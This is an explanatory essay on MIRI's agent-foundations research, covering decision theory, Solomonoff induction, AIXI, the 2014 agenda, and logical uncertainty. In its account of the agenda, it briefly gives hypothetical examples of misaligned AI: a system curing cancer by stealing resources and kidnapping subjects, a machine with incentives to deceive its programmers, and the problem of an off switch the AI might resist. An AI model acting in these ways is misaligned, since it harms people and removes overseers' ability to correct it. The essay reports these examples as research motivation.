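# Normative and descriptive readings of MIRI's agent-foundations research, and the place of logical induction

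## What do "normative" and "descriptive" mean when the subject is a mind?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the dangers of very capable artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and its first aim was to make AI arrive sooner. Yudkowsky came to worry that machines smarter than people might do enormous harm, and from 2005 the institute turned towards that risk. It took its present name in January 2013. Since 2023 it has put policy and public communication first, but for about a decade before that its most distinctive technical work was *agent foundations*, which is mathematical and philosophical research on what agents are and how they reason, decide and trust one another.

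An agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, usually in pursuit of some goal. Definitions vary in breadth. *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (2018), which compares ideas of rationality in AI with those in the study of people, counts anything that runs through a cycle of perceiving and acting. An AI system is aligned if it pursues what people want it to pursue. A misaligned system may still work well as a piece of engineering, and the better it is at reaching its goals, the more it matters that they are wrong.

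Typical questions in the field include what probability a reasoner should give to a mathematical statement it has had no time to prove or refute, how a program should decide when an exact copy of it faces the same decision, and when a machine could trust a successor smarter than itself. MIRI grouped such questions, along with the problem of how a machine should model the world, under the name highly reliable agent design (HRAD). Issawiki's *Agent foundations* page points out that the original agenda used "agent foundations" more broadly, to include error-tolerant designs and ways of specifying human values. MIRI worked mostly on HRAD, so some people may now use the two names interchangeably.

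Even when a theorem answers one of these questions, it is not obvious what the theorem is for. It might define perfect reasoning, give engineers something to build, or be true of every intelligent thing, including squirrels and companies. The usual terms for distinguishing these possibilities, "normative" and "descriptive", come from the study of human choice.

### The terms in decision theory

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) defines descriptive decision theory as characterising and explaining regularities in the choices people are disposed to make. Normative decision theory is an account of the choices they ought to be disposed to make.

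The standard norm is expected utility. Of two gambles, a person should prefer the one with the larger sum $\sum p_i u(x_i)$, where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $x_i$ and $u(x_i)$ is a number for how much they value it. John von Neumann, Oskar Morgenstern and their successors proved that anyone whose preferences obey a few axioms will choose as if they had calculated these sums, even if they never consciously do so. The axioms require that a person can rank any two gambles, that the rankings never run in a circle, and that they satisfy a technical continuity condition. The last axiom, independence, is the contentious one. It requires that someone who prefers one gamble to another still prefers it after the same third gamble is mixed into both in the same proportion.

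In 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which many people break the rule. The first choice is between A and B, and the second is between C and D, with prizes in francs.

| Option | 500 million | 100 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 100% | – |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | – | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | – | 90% |

A common response is to take A, the sure fortune, and then D, since 10% and 11% feel much the same and the prize is five times as large. No assignment of utilities fits both choices. Preferring A to B means

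$$u(100) > 0.10\,u(500) + 0.89\,u(100) + 0.01\,u(0),$$

which simplifies to $0.11\,u(100) > 0.10\,u(500) + 0.01\,u(0)$. Preferring D to C simplifies to exactly the opposite inequality. The two problems differ only in an 89% chance that both options share, worth 100 million in the first problem and nothing in the second, and by the independence axiom a shared part should make no difference.

*The Allais paradox*, Mongin's (2019) history of the example, reports that 46% of the about one hundred respondents to Allais's own 1952 poll violated expected utility. In five experimental studies published between 1968 and 1979, the rate ranged from 27% to 61%, and was highest for a version whose numbers Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had carefully tuned.

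*On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) pools 81 experiments from 29 studies and concludes that the effect is fragile. In one set of laboratory results, 36% of subjects violated expected utility when the prizes were imaginary and in the millions of dollars. With a top prize of about $28, only 5% did so when the money was imaginary and 8% when it was real. In some experiments the reverse pattern, B together with C, is the more common violation. So "people make the Allais choices" is a poor description unless it specifies the stakes and how the experimenter presented the options.

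How good the independence axiom is as a standard for choice does not depend on how many people violate it, be it 5% or 61%.

Allais, however, was attacking the norm. Mongin shows from the proceedings of a May 1952 conference in Paris that most defenders of expected utility were already willing to admit that real people do not follow it. Paul Samuelson gave up its empirical validity and defended its "normative interest". Allais had little reason to refute a description that his opponents had conceded. He claimed that a very prudent and perfectly rational person could choose A and D, because certainty is worth having for its own sake. But most later decision theorists took his example as an experiment about behaviour. The gambles and the algebra are the same on either view, but the views differ on whether a person who picks A and D has made a mistake. Counting how many people pick them cannot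 settle that by itself.

*Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making* (Bell, Raiffa and Tversky, 1988) places a third category, the prescriptive, between the normative and the descriptive. Prescriptive advice helps actual people, with their limited attention and mixed feelings, to choose better. In the book's example, a Mr Johnson cannot decide between two options because they differ in too many ways at once. An adviser invents an intermediate option, such that Johnson comfortably prefers the first option to the invented one and the invented one to the second. If Johnson accepts that his preferences should not run in a circle, he should choose the first option. This method is not descriptive, because Johnson would not have used it on his own, and it is not normative, because inventing options is not part of ideal rationality. A careful adviser will also check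 whether a different invented option would have led Johnson just as comfortably to the opposite choice.

Bell and colleagues held that descriptive models should be judged by how well they fit observed choices, normative models by whether they are acceptable idealisations of rational choice, and prescriptive models by whether they help people decide better. An argument against a model in one role therefore does not necessarily count against it in another.

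### Minds that nobody has built yet

In human decision theory, the decision maker already exists. An experimenter can test a description on volunteers, and an adviser has to work with how the client already thinks. When MIRI began its work, the machines it worried about did not exist, and how they reasoned would depend on the people who built them. "How should it reason?" can then be a question about what ideal reasoning is, much as Samuelson and Allais argued over ideal choice, or about what to build, given the available hardware and the consequences of getting it wrong. The two questions are easy to confuse because an engineer, unlike an adviser, can hope to build the ideal reasoner instead of coaching an imperfect one.

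The answers can differ widely. *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* argues that AI should aim for human reasoning as it is, faults included. Its reasons are that people need to understand the machines they deal with, and that they find things that are almost human but not quite unsettling (the "uncanny valley"). A perfectly rational machine would be both strange and hard to follow. The uncanny-valley argument is weak because the evidence for the effect is inconsistent, as the paper concedes in a footnote. The argument from comprehension is better, but it applies to machines meant to work alongside people at roughly their level, and the paper expressly sets aside mathematical ideals such as AIXI, the one most important to MIRI. Even so, the paper clearly accepts one account of ideal rationality and recommends that engineers build something else.

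This section distinguishes three kinds of claim. An *ideal standard* defines perfect or good reasoning, whether or not anything meets it. A *design proposal* specifies what engineers should build. A *description* describes what existing or future reasoners are like. A normative reading of MIRI's research treats it as an ideal standard, a design proposal or both, and a descriptive reading treats it as a theory of what intelligence or agency is wherever it occurs.

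Sorting programs show that an instruction can be correct as a standard, a proposal or a description without being correct as the other two. Suppose each student in a beginners' class has written a program to put five numbers in order, and the ideal is the fewest comparisons in the worst case. Five numbers have 120 possible orders, and six yes-or-no comparisons can distinguish only 64, so no method can guarantee success with fewer than seven. *Merge insertion* never needs more than seven, so "sort by merge insertion" is correct as an ideal standard. It is bad advice for the class, because a computer compares two numbers almost instantly and the method's bookkeeping takes more time than it saves. The teacher instead recommends *insertion sort*, which takes each number in turn and slots it into place among those already in order. It can need ten comparisons, so it misses the ideal, but it is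 short, quick and hard to get wrong. The students have all written *bubble sort*, which runs through the list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are out of order. "Sort by merge insertion" is therefore true only as a standard, "sort by insertion sort" only as a proposal, and "sort by bubble sort" only as a description of the students' programs.

Independent claims can still support one another, given some further argument. Economists routinely use expected utility, a norm, as a first approximation to how people behave in markets. Bell and colleagues give the justification that if behaviour strayed too far from the norm, a few people would exploit the deviations for profit, and learning would push everyone back towards it. This could be false of a particular market. Predicting the behaviour of real machines from a theory of ideal reasoners requires a similar claim, that some pressure from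 training, competition or evolution pushes real systems towards the ideal. Basing a design on the ideal requires a different argument, that engineers can get close to it and that getting close is good enough.

### The ideals MIRI started from

MIRI did not have to invent its first ideals. Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of AI, had published an idealised method of prediction in 1964. Take the data so far to be a string $x$ of zeros and ones, and consider every computer program whose output begins with $x$. Each program is a hypothesis about where the data come from. Give a program of length $\ell(p)$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell(p)}$, so that every extra bit halves its weight, and add up:

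$$M(x) = \sum_{p \,:\, U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where $U$ is a fixed universal computer. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is $M(x1)/M(x)$. After 01010101, the short program that prints "01" for ever carries far more weight than a long one that prints those eight digits and then switches to something else, so the method expects a 0. This is Solomonoff induction, and the case for it as an ideal is a strong theorem. If any computable process generates the data, even a random one with computable probabilities, the method's total expected squared error over an infinite future is finite, and the bound grows only with the length of the shortest program for that process. The catch is that no computer can run it. Working out the weights would mean knowing, for every program, whether it will ever print the required string, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can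 settle questions of that kind in general.

Solomonoff's method only predicts. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, turned it into an agent around 2000 and named the result AIXI. At each step AIXI takes an action $a$ and receives an observation $o$ and a numerical reward $r$. To choose its action at step $k$, with the last step at $m$, it computes

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

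The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over every program $q$ that, given the whole sequence of actions, would return exactly that sequence of observations and rewards, with shorter programs again getting more weight. The bracketed term is the total reward still to come. The alternating sums and maxima average over what the environment might do, on the assumption that AIXI will choose the best action at every later step. The result is expected utility, with reward as the utility and Solomonoff's weights as the probabilities. AIXI fails as a design because, like Solomonoff induction, it is uncomputable. It also stands outside the world it acts on. It sends out actions and receives observations, but its computation happens nowhere in the environment, so nothing there can damage or copy it, and it cannot run out of memory. Any real machine will be part of the world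 and smaller than it.

MIRI set out its technical agenda in 2014, and one of its main concerns was the gap between AIXI and a real machine. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors published logical induction, a theory of reasoning about unproved mathematical claims. In 2018, Abram Demski and Garrabrant published *Embedded Agency*, on agents that are part of the world they reason about. In February 2023, mattmacdermott's LessWrong post *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency* explicitly divided the field and placed logical induction on the normative side. By 2026, researchers were using logical induction as a basis for descriptive work.

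## Did MIRI's early agenda set out to build an aligned agent?

In 2013, some of the people running MIRI thought the institute might one day have to build a superintelligent machine itself. The technical agenda it published the following year is mostly a set of questions about what a design for such a machine would have to achieve. It contains no design, but the answers were intended to help whoever built the machine. Much of the later argument about whether MIRI "meant to build an agent" comes from inferring the institute's plan from the content of its papers, or the reverse.

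### The 2014 agenda

MIRI researchers Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein set out the agenda in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014). An earlier version was titled *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. Soares and Fallenstein see three challenges in making an aligned system that is smarter than people: creating an agent that will reliably pursue the goals it is given, formally specifying beneficial goals, and ensuring that the agent helps its programmers improve its design, given that early versions will contain mistakes.

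A machine could be reliable and still be a disaster. In one of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, a system built to cure cancer does so by stealing resources and kidnapping test subjects. The agenda still gives reliability the most space, under the heading of highly reliable agent designs (HRAD), because the two researchers thought it raised the most questions that anyone could work on at the time.

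MIRI chose problems for the agenda using four filters. A problem had to be *tractable*, meaning concrete enough for immediate progress. It had to be *uncrowded*, so the agenda leaves out program verification, which it calls "absolutely crucial" but which plenty of people already worked on. It had to be *focused*, so that a solution would help people design aligned systems rather than intelligent systems in general. And it had to be *unsafe to delegate to machines*. A capable automated engineer could do good work on computer vision even if its own vision were poor, and most goals would give it a reason to do so. But nobody should ask a machine that has incentives to deceive its programmers to work out how to remove those incentives.

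These filters already make the agenda an odd sort of blueprint. A blueprint has to include every necessary part of a machine, but a small institute choosing where to spend its time can leave out problems that other people are working on.

### Four questions about reliable agents

The case for HRAD starts from an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell in 2002. They used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by mutation and selection, to evolve a circuit that produces an oscillating signal. The algorithm found a circuit that used the tracks on the board as a radio to amplify signals from nearby computers. Testing designs on a simulated board without radio waves would not have revealed this possibility. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that even extensive testing is not enough for a machine smarter than its makers, and that people also need to understand why it should behave well. They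 identify four topics where that understanding was missing.

*Realistic world-models* are about learning in a world that contains the learner. For a predictor outside the world, Solomonoff induction specifies which worlds are possible, how much weight each gets, and what counts as predicting well. Soares and Fallenstein want the equivalent for an agent run by its environment, which means specifying which environments contain a given program, what makes one of them simpler than another, and how to score the agent. Giving the agent a goal is also difficult. Suppose engineers want a machine to make as much diamond as possible, and define diamond by its arrangement of carbon atoms. The machine must be able to find carbon atoms in its own model of the world, and still find them after it learns that atoms consist of smaller things.

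*Decision theory* is about identifying the best action available to such an agent, given a description of its environment and its preferences.

*Logical uncertainty* is the uncertainty of a reasoner who lacks the time to work out what its knowledge implies. For example, someone with a complete plan of a complicated box of ramps and levers may still be unsure which of two chutes a ball dropped into it will come out of, because working through the plan takes too long. Ordinary probability theory can't represent this uncertainty because it assumes logical omniscience, so that anyone who knows the mechanism also knows where the ball comes out. The agenda's question is what would make a satisfactory prior, or starting set of probabilities, over mathematical sentences, if a reasoner with limited time must be able to approximate it. Several researchers had proposed priors by 2014, but none seemed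 fully satisfactory.

*Vingean reflection*, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is about trusting a smarter successor. A machine about to rewrite itself cannot check what the new version would do in every situation, because if it could, the new version would not be smarter. It has to reason about the new version in general terms, and the natural argument is "my successor reasons as I do, my reasoning is sound, so my successor's reasoning is sound". For a machine that relies on formal proof, this argument conflicts with Löb's theorem. If a sufficiently strong formal system can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$", it can also prove $P$. A system that endorsed all its own proofs would therefore prove every statement, including false ones. Soares and Fallenstein call this the Löbian obstacle.

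### A program against its own copy

Soares and Fallenstein show a flaw in the obvious answer to the decision-theory question, which is to work out what would happen after each available action and take the action with the best result. In their example, a deterministic program plays a prisoner's dilemma against a perfect copy of itself. They give no payoffs, but the usual ones work. Each program cooperates or defects, and the left program's score is listed first.

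| | Right cooperates | Right defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Left cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Left defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it physically brings about. The programs run on separate machines, so nothing that Left does can affect Right. If $p$ is the probability that Right cooperates, Left can expect

$$3p \text{ from cooperating, and } 5p + (1-p) = 1 + 4p \text{ from defecting.}$$

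Defecting is better by $1+p$, whatever $p$ is. Right does the same sum, both defect, and each scores 1.

But the programs are identical and deterministic, so they will do the same thing, and the only possible scores in the table are 3 each if they cooperate or 1 each if they defect. On this view Left should cooperate, and Soares and Fallenstein say that causal reasoning "misidentifies" defection as the best strategy.

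Turning this into a general rule is much harder. Suppose Left cooperates. Then "Left defects" contradicts what the program's code implies, so it is false in the same way that "7 is even" is false. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, including that Left would score a million by defecting, so a usable theory has to specify which consequences count.

The theory also can't rely only on how often the two programs agree. Soares and Fallenstein ask what happens if the other program does the same thing only 98% of the time. If the match rate is $q$, and Left may assume that rate holds whichever action Left takes, then cooperating is worth $3q$ and defecting is worth $q + 5(1-q) = 5 - 4q$. At 98% that is 2.94 against 1.08, and cooperation wins for any $q$ above 5/7, or about 71%. But if Right is a one-line program that always cooperates, and Left cooperates in 98% of its games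 for unrelated reasons, the match rate is still 98%. Left would then do better to defect, since Right will cooperate anyway. The theory therefore has to consider whether Right's output depends on the same computation as Left's, and in 2014 nobody had a satisfactory formal account of that.

Mihály Bárász and colleagues had made partial progress by writing programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma by reading each other's source code and acting on what they can prove about each other. One such program cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. When it plays against its copy, Löb's theorem helps instead of being an obstacle. The program can prove that if there is a proof of mutual cooperation, then both will cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists, so both cooperate. The method also works between some programs that are not identical, and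 a defector cannot exploit it. These programs ran, but they can only play this game.

"Cooperate with your copy" is an ideal standard in the previous section's sense. Someone can accept it without knowing how to build a machine that meets it, or can reject it. The philosopher David Lewis, whom Soares and Fallenstein cite on this case, defended causal decision theory and its verdict. As with Allais's gambles, the two sides disagree about who is making the mistake.

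The agenda is also fairly clear that its standard is normative and does not describe how machines will reason. Soares and Fallenstein thought causal reasoning, despite its faults, might be good enough to support a smarter-than-human system. If such a machine defected against its copies, that would confirm their worry without refuting their decision theory.

### Signs of a design

There is evidence that the agenda was about designing something. Soares and Fallenstein describe the challenge of reliability as "finding an agent architecture" that can be aligned with some goal. They want to focus on the understanding people would need to build a "minimal reliable generally intelligent system". They also write that an ideal decision theory could reveal a procedure "for real agents to approximate".

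MIRI's researchers use evaluative vocabulary throughout. They ask what makes a decision "good" and a prior "satisfactory", while a biologist describing how squirrels forage would need neither word. This is evidence for a normative reading in general, but it does not show that they were proposing a design, because people also use these words to judge chess problems and proofs without building anything.

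The restriction to focused tools is better evidence for a design purpose. Soares and Fallenstein were trying to screen out work that would help with intelligent systems in general, as a theory of intelligence wherever it occurs would. They did not entirely succeed, because their subject matter was wider than alignment. Near the end of the agenda, they concede that progress on their topics might well make it easier to design intelligent systems of every kind, and that some people think decision theory and logical uncertainty sound like generic AI theory. They argue that the benefit to alignment would be larger, because someone could build a powerful system from heuristics that nobody understands, but it is unlikely that anyone could then align it.

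### Chess without a chess program

Soares and Fallenstein's definition of their aim is the best evidence for reading the agenda as a search for understanding. They say that formally understanding a system means knowing precisely what problem it is meant to solve and precisely why it should solve that problem. The first part is theoretical, so researchers could start on it in 2014, but the second has to wait until there are practical smarter-than-human systems.

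Their model is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued in an essay that the Mechanical Turk, a touring machine that supposedly played chess, must be a hoax. He reasoned that each step in a calculating machine is determined by the one before, but a chess position doesn't determine the next move, so no mechanism could choose one. The Turk did have a man inside, but Poe was wrong about what mechanisms can do. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly. It would list every legal continuation to the end of the game, mark each final position as a win, draw or loss, and work backwards, assuming that each player always picks the best option. A move that lets the opponent choose between losing and winning therefore counts as a loss, and a move that forces a draw is better.

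No computer can build the full tree, because there are far too many possible games. But the tree explains what practical programs do. A program that looks eight moves ahead and then counts the pieces uses that count to estimate the value that the rest of the tree would have given. Without the idea of a tree, it would be hard to say what the count estimates. Someone who understands this can say when the estimate is likely to fail, for instance in the middle of an exchange of queens.

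Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do for general intelligence what Shannon had done for chess. They say a theory of reliable decision-making would be useful "even if it is too idealized to be directly implemented". In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), a blog post explaining the agenda, Soares adds that the point of a formal understanding "is not to run the resulting algorithms". Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion 46 years after Shannon's discovery, did not run his idealized algorithm either, since it did not compute a full game tree.

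A chess game tree describes the problem that every player faces, good or bad, and sets a standard for solving it: reaching the best result that the opponent cannot prevent. It is neither a theory of chess players nor a program. A footnote in the agenda suggests that MIRI wanted the same kind of thing for intelligence. It cites an ideal standard for agents, a formula by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter that scores them on how much reward they would collect across all computable environments. The footnote calls this the "type of formalization we are looking for", but adds that it makes too many simplifying assumptions.

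The analogy with chess makes the agenda's problem look better defined than it is. Shannon only had to explain how to win, because the rules of chess were fixed and everyone agreed on what counted as winning. In decision theory, people still disagree about what counts as winning, as the twin prisoner's dilemma shows.

*MIRI's Approach* also shows how close this kind of understanding comes to design. Soares picks problems by asking what people would be unable to solve even if the challenge were far simpler. For example, nobody could write a program whose only goal was to fill the universe with diamond, even given a computer the size of Jupiter and some robotic factories. People did know in principle how to write one that collects rewards from an indestructible box, since a version of AIXI limited to hypotheses of a certain length would do it. The diamond problem is harder because the program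 must identify diamond within its hypotheses. A solution would be a program, and so a sort of design, even though nobody could run it. Soares also expected that any highly reliable AI would need at least some components "built from the ground up for safety and transparency".

### Rockets and confusion

Readers kept asking what logical uncertainty had to do with safety. In *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* (2016), Soares answered with an analogy to a civilisation that has learned to fly without learning calculus or celestial mechanics, and now wants to land on the Moon. Its engineers are trying to stop rockets from exploding, while a few theorists are asking how to fire a cannonball into orbit around a perfectly spherical Earth with no air. The engineers think this is silly, because nobody will fire rockets out of cannons.

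For a cannonball to follow a circular orbit just above the ground, gravity must supply exactly the acceleration that keeps it on its circle, so $v^2/R = g$. With $g$ at 9.8 metres per second squared and the Earth's radius $R$ at 6,370 kilometres, the ball must leave the cannon horizontally at about 7.9 kilometres per second. Nobody could build a rocket from this calculation alone, but a civilisation that cannot do it should not be aiming one at the Moon.

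Soares made a similar point about logical uncertainty. The best theories of rational agents assumed logical omniscience, which no real machine has, so people could not use those theories to reason about real machines. This was his concern, rather than that an AI might cause a catastrophe by getting some mathematics wrong. He wrote that the goal of alignment research at that stage was "not to solve particular engineering problems" but to develop a shared language and tools for evaluating proposed designs.

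The rocket analogy is limited. Celestial mechanics helps an engineer predict any rocket's motion, because every rocket obeys Newton's laws. But a machine need not reason as an ideal theory recommends, and the 2014 agenda allows that a very powerful one might not. A theory of good reasoning therefore helps predict a machine's behavior only if there is some further reason to think the machine reasons well.

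Soares was blunter later in 2016. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, had asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess three MIRI papers, and several doubted that the work would ever apply to practical systems. One paper was about programs that prove theorems about their own proofs. Soares replied in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016) that building practical AI out of such programs "is in no way the goal". He responded to the slowness of another paper's algorithm by saying that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. The existing ideals of induction were uncomputable, he argued, so one that took doubly exponential time was progress simply because a computer could in principle run it.

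In the same document, Soares hoped that basic theory might shift the whole field towards a kind of AI that people could understand in a principled way, a change as large as the one from hand-written expert systems to deep learning. In an appendix, Yudkowsky sets out the stages of work on one problem, how to give a machine an off switch that it has no incentive to press or to protect. First people realise that the problem is open. Then someone solves it for a machine with unlimited computing power. "Much later", someone finds a version that works with whatever machine-learning techniques are in use. Yudkowsky expected most of the near-term benefit to come from stating problems clearly, and he expected deployable solutions to take a long time.

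By 2018 MIRI called this aim *deconfusion*, which Soares's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* defines as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He gives the example of infinity. When he was ten, he wondered what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, and the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By twenty he was no cleverer than Georg Cantor, but learning the concepts that Cantor and others had worked out had cleared up his confusion. Soares says agent foundations is meant to give future developers an unobstructed view of the alignment problem, rather than to tell them directly how to build an aligned machine.

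MIRI's use of the term "deconfusion" probably had little to do with lowering its target after the fact, because the agenda already contained the chess analogy and the remark about theories too idealised to implement. MIRI was also still interested in building things in 2018. In the same update, it announced a search for new foundations for optimisation, designed for transparency from the start, as an alternative to the gradient descent that trains neural networks. Soares describes this work as continuous with agent foundations, and it involved writing a lot of code.

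### What MIRI intended

In *Modeling versus Implementation* (2025), Cole Wyeth, who works on agent foundations, wrote that as he understood it "MIRI intended to build principled glass-box agents based on Bayesian decision theory". A glass-box agent is one whose reasoning people can inspect. Wyeth thought this history explained why researchers close to MIRI still tend to want theories that someone could eventually run, and he did not criticise them for it. He mostly uses theories to model superintelligent agents.

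David Manheim replied that the claim was "not just misleading, but wrong". He said highly reliable agents were a goal in the way that building rockets might be a goal for a high-school physics student who knows there is a great deal to learn first. In his account, MIRI's researchers were trying to find out what they did not know, and did not assume that Bayesian decision theory or glass-box agents would work. He says they gave up largely because deconfusion was so slow that, as systems based on language models advanced, they no longer expected to build reliable systems in time.

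Manheim had studied the question before. He and Issa Rice had collected the arguments for HRAD from papers, forum posts and conversations with experts, and Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, distinguish four ways it might help:

- *Incidental utility*: HRAD teaches people something useful about AI safety, whether or not other research would teach them more.
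- *Deconfusion*: people have no hope of aligning advanced AI while they are this confused about agency, and HRAD makes them less confused. The final theory need not be precise.
- *Precise specification*: HRAD yields a theory so exact that people can build an agent from the ground up and understand it.
- *Prediction*: HRAD yields a theory so exact that people can take any agent, even an opaque neural network, and say roughly what it will do.

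Rice and Manheim express the difference between specification and prediction in logical notation. Let $P(x)$ mean that people can satisfactorily understand and predict the advanced AI system $x$. Precise specification requires only $\exists x\,P(x)$, meaning that $P$ holds for at least one system, which the builders may choose. Prediction requires $\forall x\,P(x)$, so it has to cover any system that anyone builds. A description therefore requires much more than a design proposal, since it corresponds to the universal claim rather than the existential one.

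In his reply to Wyeth, Manheim recalled that only two of the paths involved building agents. By the paper's definitions, only precise specification clearly does, so the paper supports him slightly more than he remembered. It also offers Wyeth some support, since Rice and Manheim report that Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, expected people to manage precise specification eventually, though Demski did not necessarily claim to be working towards it. They found no MIRI researcher who had argued for prediction, only John Wentworth, who worked elsewhere.

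The critics often objected to different paths. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought MIRI's theories would always be too imprecise to support several further layers of theory or engineering. If deconfusion delivers only an imprecise theory, this objection counts against it too. Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, expected the details of good reasoning to be messy, in which case there may be no exact theory to find. Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy doubted that even an exact theory would apply to practical systems. Someone who wanted only a clearer statement of the problem could accept Christiano's and Dewey's points and still continue the research.

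### The plan to build Friendly AI

Wei Dai, whose updateless decision theory Soares and Fallenstein had singled out as promising, remembers MIRI's ambitions differently from Manheim. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), he says that MIRI's plan around 2013 was to build a "world-altering Friendly AI" ("Friendly AI" is the older name for an aligned superintelligence). Dai had argued against the plan since 2004. He thought a small team could never be confident that it had found every hidden safety problem, so it would either not launch the AI, which would make the plan pointless, or launch it recklessly.

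His evidence includes *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013), a post by Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director. In a footnote, Muehlhauser says that Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI in particular, "or at least, a functional equivalent", creating Friendly AI. Muehlhauser was less sure that MIRI should try. When the two revised the institute's bylaws in early 2013, they compromised on a list of purposes. MIRI would do research, raise awareness, advise people and, "as necessary, implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals", though Muehlhauser hoped this last step would not be necessary.

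(Another footnote to the post separates normative, descriptive and prescriptive models of decision-making, much as Bell and colleagues did. Muehlhauser applies the distinction to people giving money to charity and does not mention machines.)

Several people disputed Dai's account in the comments. Dai had originally written that MIRI planned for its AI "to take over the world", but softened this after talking to two of them. One commenter, who reported spending several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, remembered a plan to make technical progress, create a public research field and improve the judgement of key decision-makers. Another recalled that MIRI deliberately switched around 2016 from planning an AI that would run the world well to planning a limited one that would stabilise it. Dai replied that he was mostly describing an earlier period and that people at MIRI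 had different intentions. He said Yudkowsky was the keenest to be personally involved in building something.

MIRI's bylaws show that it kept open the option of building a superintelligence, and its most influential researcher favoured using that option. This is evidence about the institute's strategy, but it leaves open what the papers were for. MIRI could have intended to build a superintelligence and still spent its early years on theory, just as a space agency planning a Moon landing might first study celestial mechanics. Muehlhauser's reasons for turning MIRI towards technical work in 2013 seem not to have depended on MIRI building anything. In the transcript of a strategy conversation that October, a speaker who is apparently Muehlhauser says that someone had to start making technical progress because no one else would, and that he expected some strategic insights to come only from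 doing the research.

Wyeth's phrase "based on Bayesian decision theory" has better support than Manheim allows, though the support comes from Yudkowsky and not from the agenda. In MIRI's summary of the same conversation (2014), Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, thought that statistical methods could be very robust and that logical approaches were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. Yudkowsky replied that Friendly AI would have to rely on "lawful probabilistic reasoning combined with a transparent utility function". This requirement describes a design close to the one Wyeth says MIRI wanted to build.

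The following year, Soares and Fallenstein treated the Bayesian ideal as something that needs repair. It assumes logical omniscience, which no machine can have, and it does not define what would happen if a deterministic program did something that it will not in fact do. They could not have specified a Bayesian agent on those terms. They were still asking what should replace ordinary probability when a reasoner knows all the axioms but has not had time to prove the theorem.

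## Why did the search for a logical prior end in a betting criterion?

The agenda gives the example of a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine made of ramps and levers. If a reasoner does not know which machine is in the box, ordinary probability theory works well. The reasoner gives each possible machine a probability and revises the probabilities as balls come out. The theory fails when the reasoner has complete drawings of the machine but no time to trace the ball's path, because it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the reasoner already knows everything that follows from what it knows. Soares and Fallenstein thought almost all of a smarter-than-human AI's reasoning would resemble the case with the drawings. Working out what a plan will lead to, or what software will do, usually takes more deduction than there is time for.

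*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) shows how strong the assumption is. In probability theory, if $A$ implies $B$, then $P(A) \le P(B)$. Let $B$ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If $B$ is true, a long enough calculation proves it. In logic, every statement implies a proven one, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies $B$, and the reasoner must be at least as sure of $B$ as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If $B$ is false, the same goes for its negation. The rules therefore forbid a probability of about 10%, which would be sensible for someone who has not done the calculation.

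### Coherence

In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman worked out what it means to put probabilities on the sentences of a formal theory $T$, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. As Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, state the conditions, an assignment $P$ is *coherent* if

$$P(\varphi)=1 \ \text{ whenever } T \text{ proves } \varphi,$$
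$$P(\varphi\lor\psi)=P(\varphi)+P(\psi)\ \text{ whenever } T \text{ proves } \neg(\varphi\land\psi).$$

Gaifman proved that any coherent $P$ amounts to a probability distribution over complete consistent theories. Each complete theory extends $T$ and contains every sentence or its negation, and $P(\varphi)$ is the total weight of the theories that contain $\varphi$. Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic leaves some sentences undecided, so it has many completions. "Peano arithmetic is consistent" is one of the undecided sentences, so a coherent reasoner may give it a probability of 90%. But any calculation that finishes has the same result in every completion. This includes the digits of π and the path of the ball, since "the ball comes out at the top" translates into a sentence of arithmetic. A coherent $P$ therefore gives every statement about such a result a probability of 0 or 1, and represents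 what a reasoner might believe after thinking for ever.

No computer can calculate such a $P$. If one could, a program could use it to sort sentences into "high" and "low", with every provable sentence in "high" and every refutable one in "low". Another program $d$ could then look up the sentence "$d$ outputs 0" and output 1 if the sentence is in "high" and 0 if it is in "low". Either way $d$ stops, so arithmetic can prove what it outputs. The sentence is therefore refutable if it was in "high" and provable if it was in "low". It is missorted in both cases, so the sorting program cannot exist.

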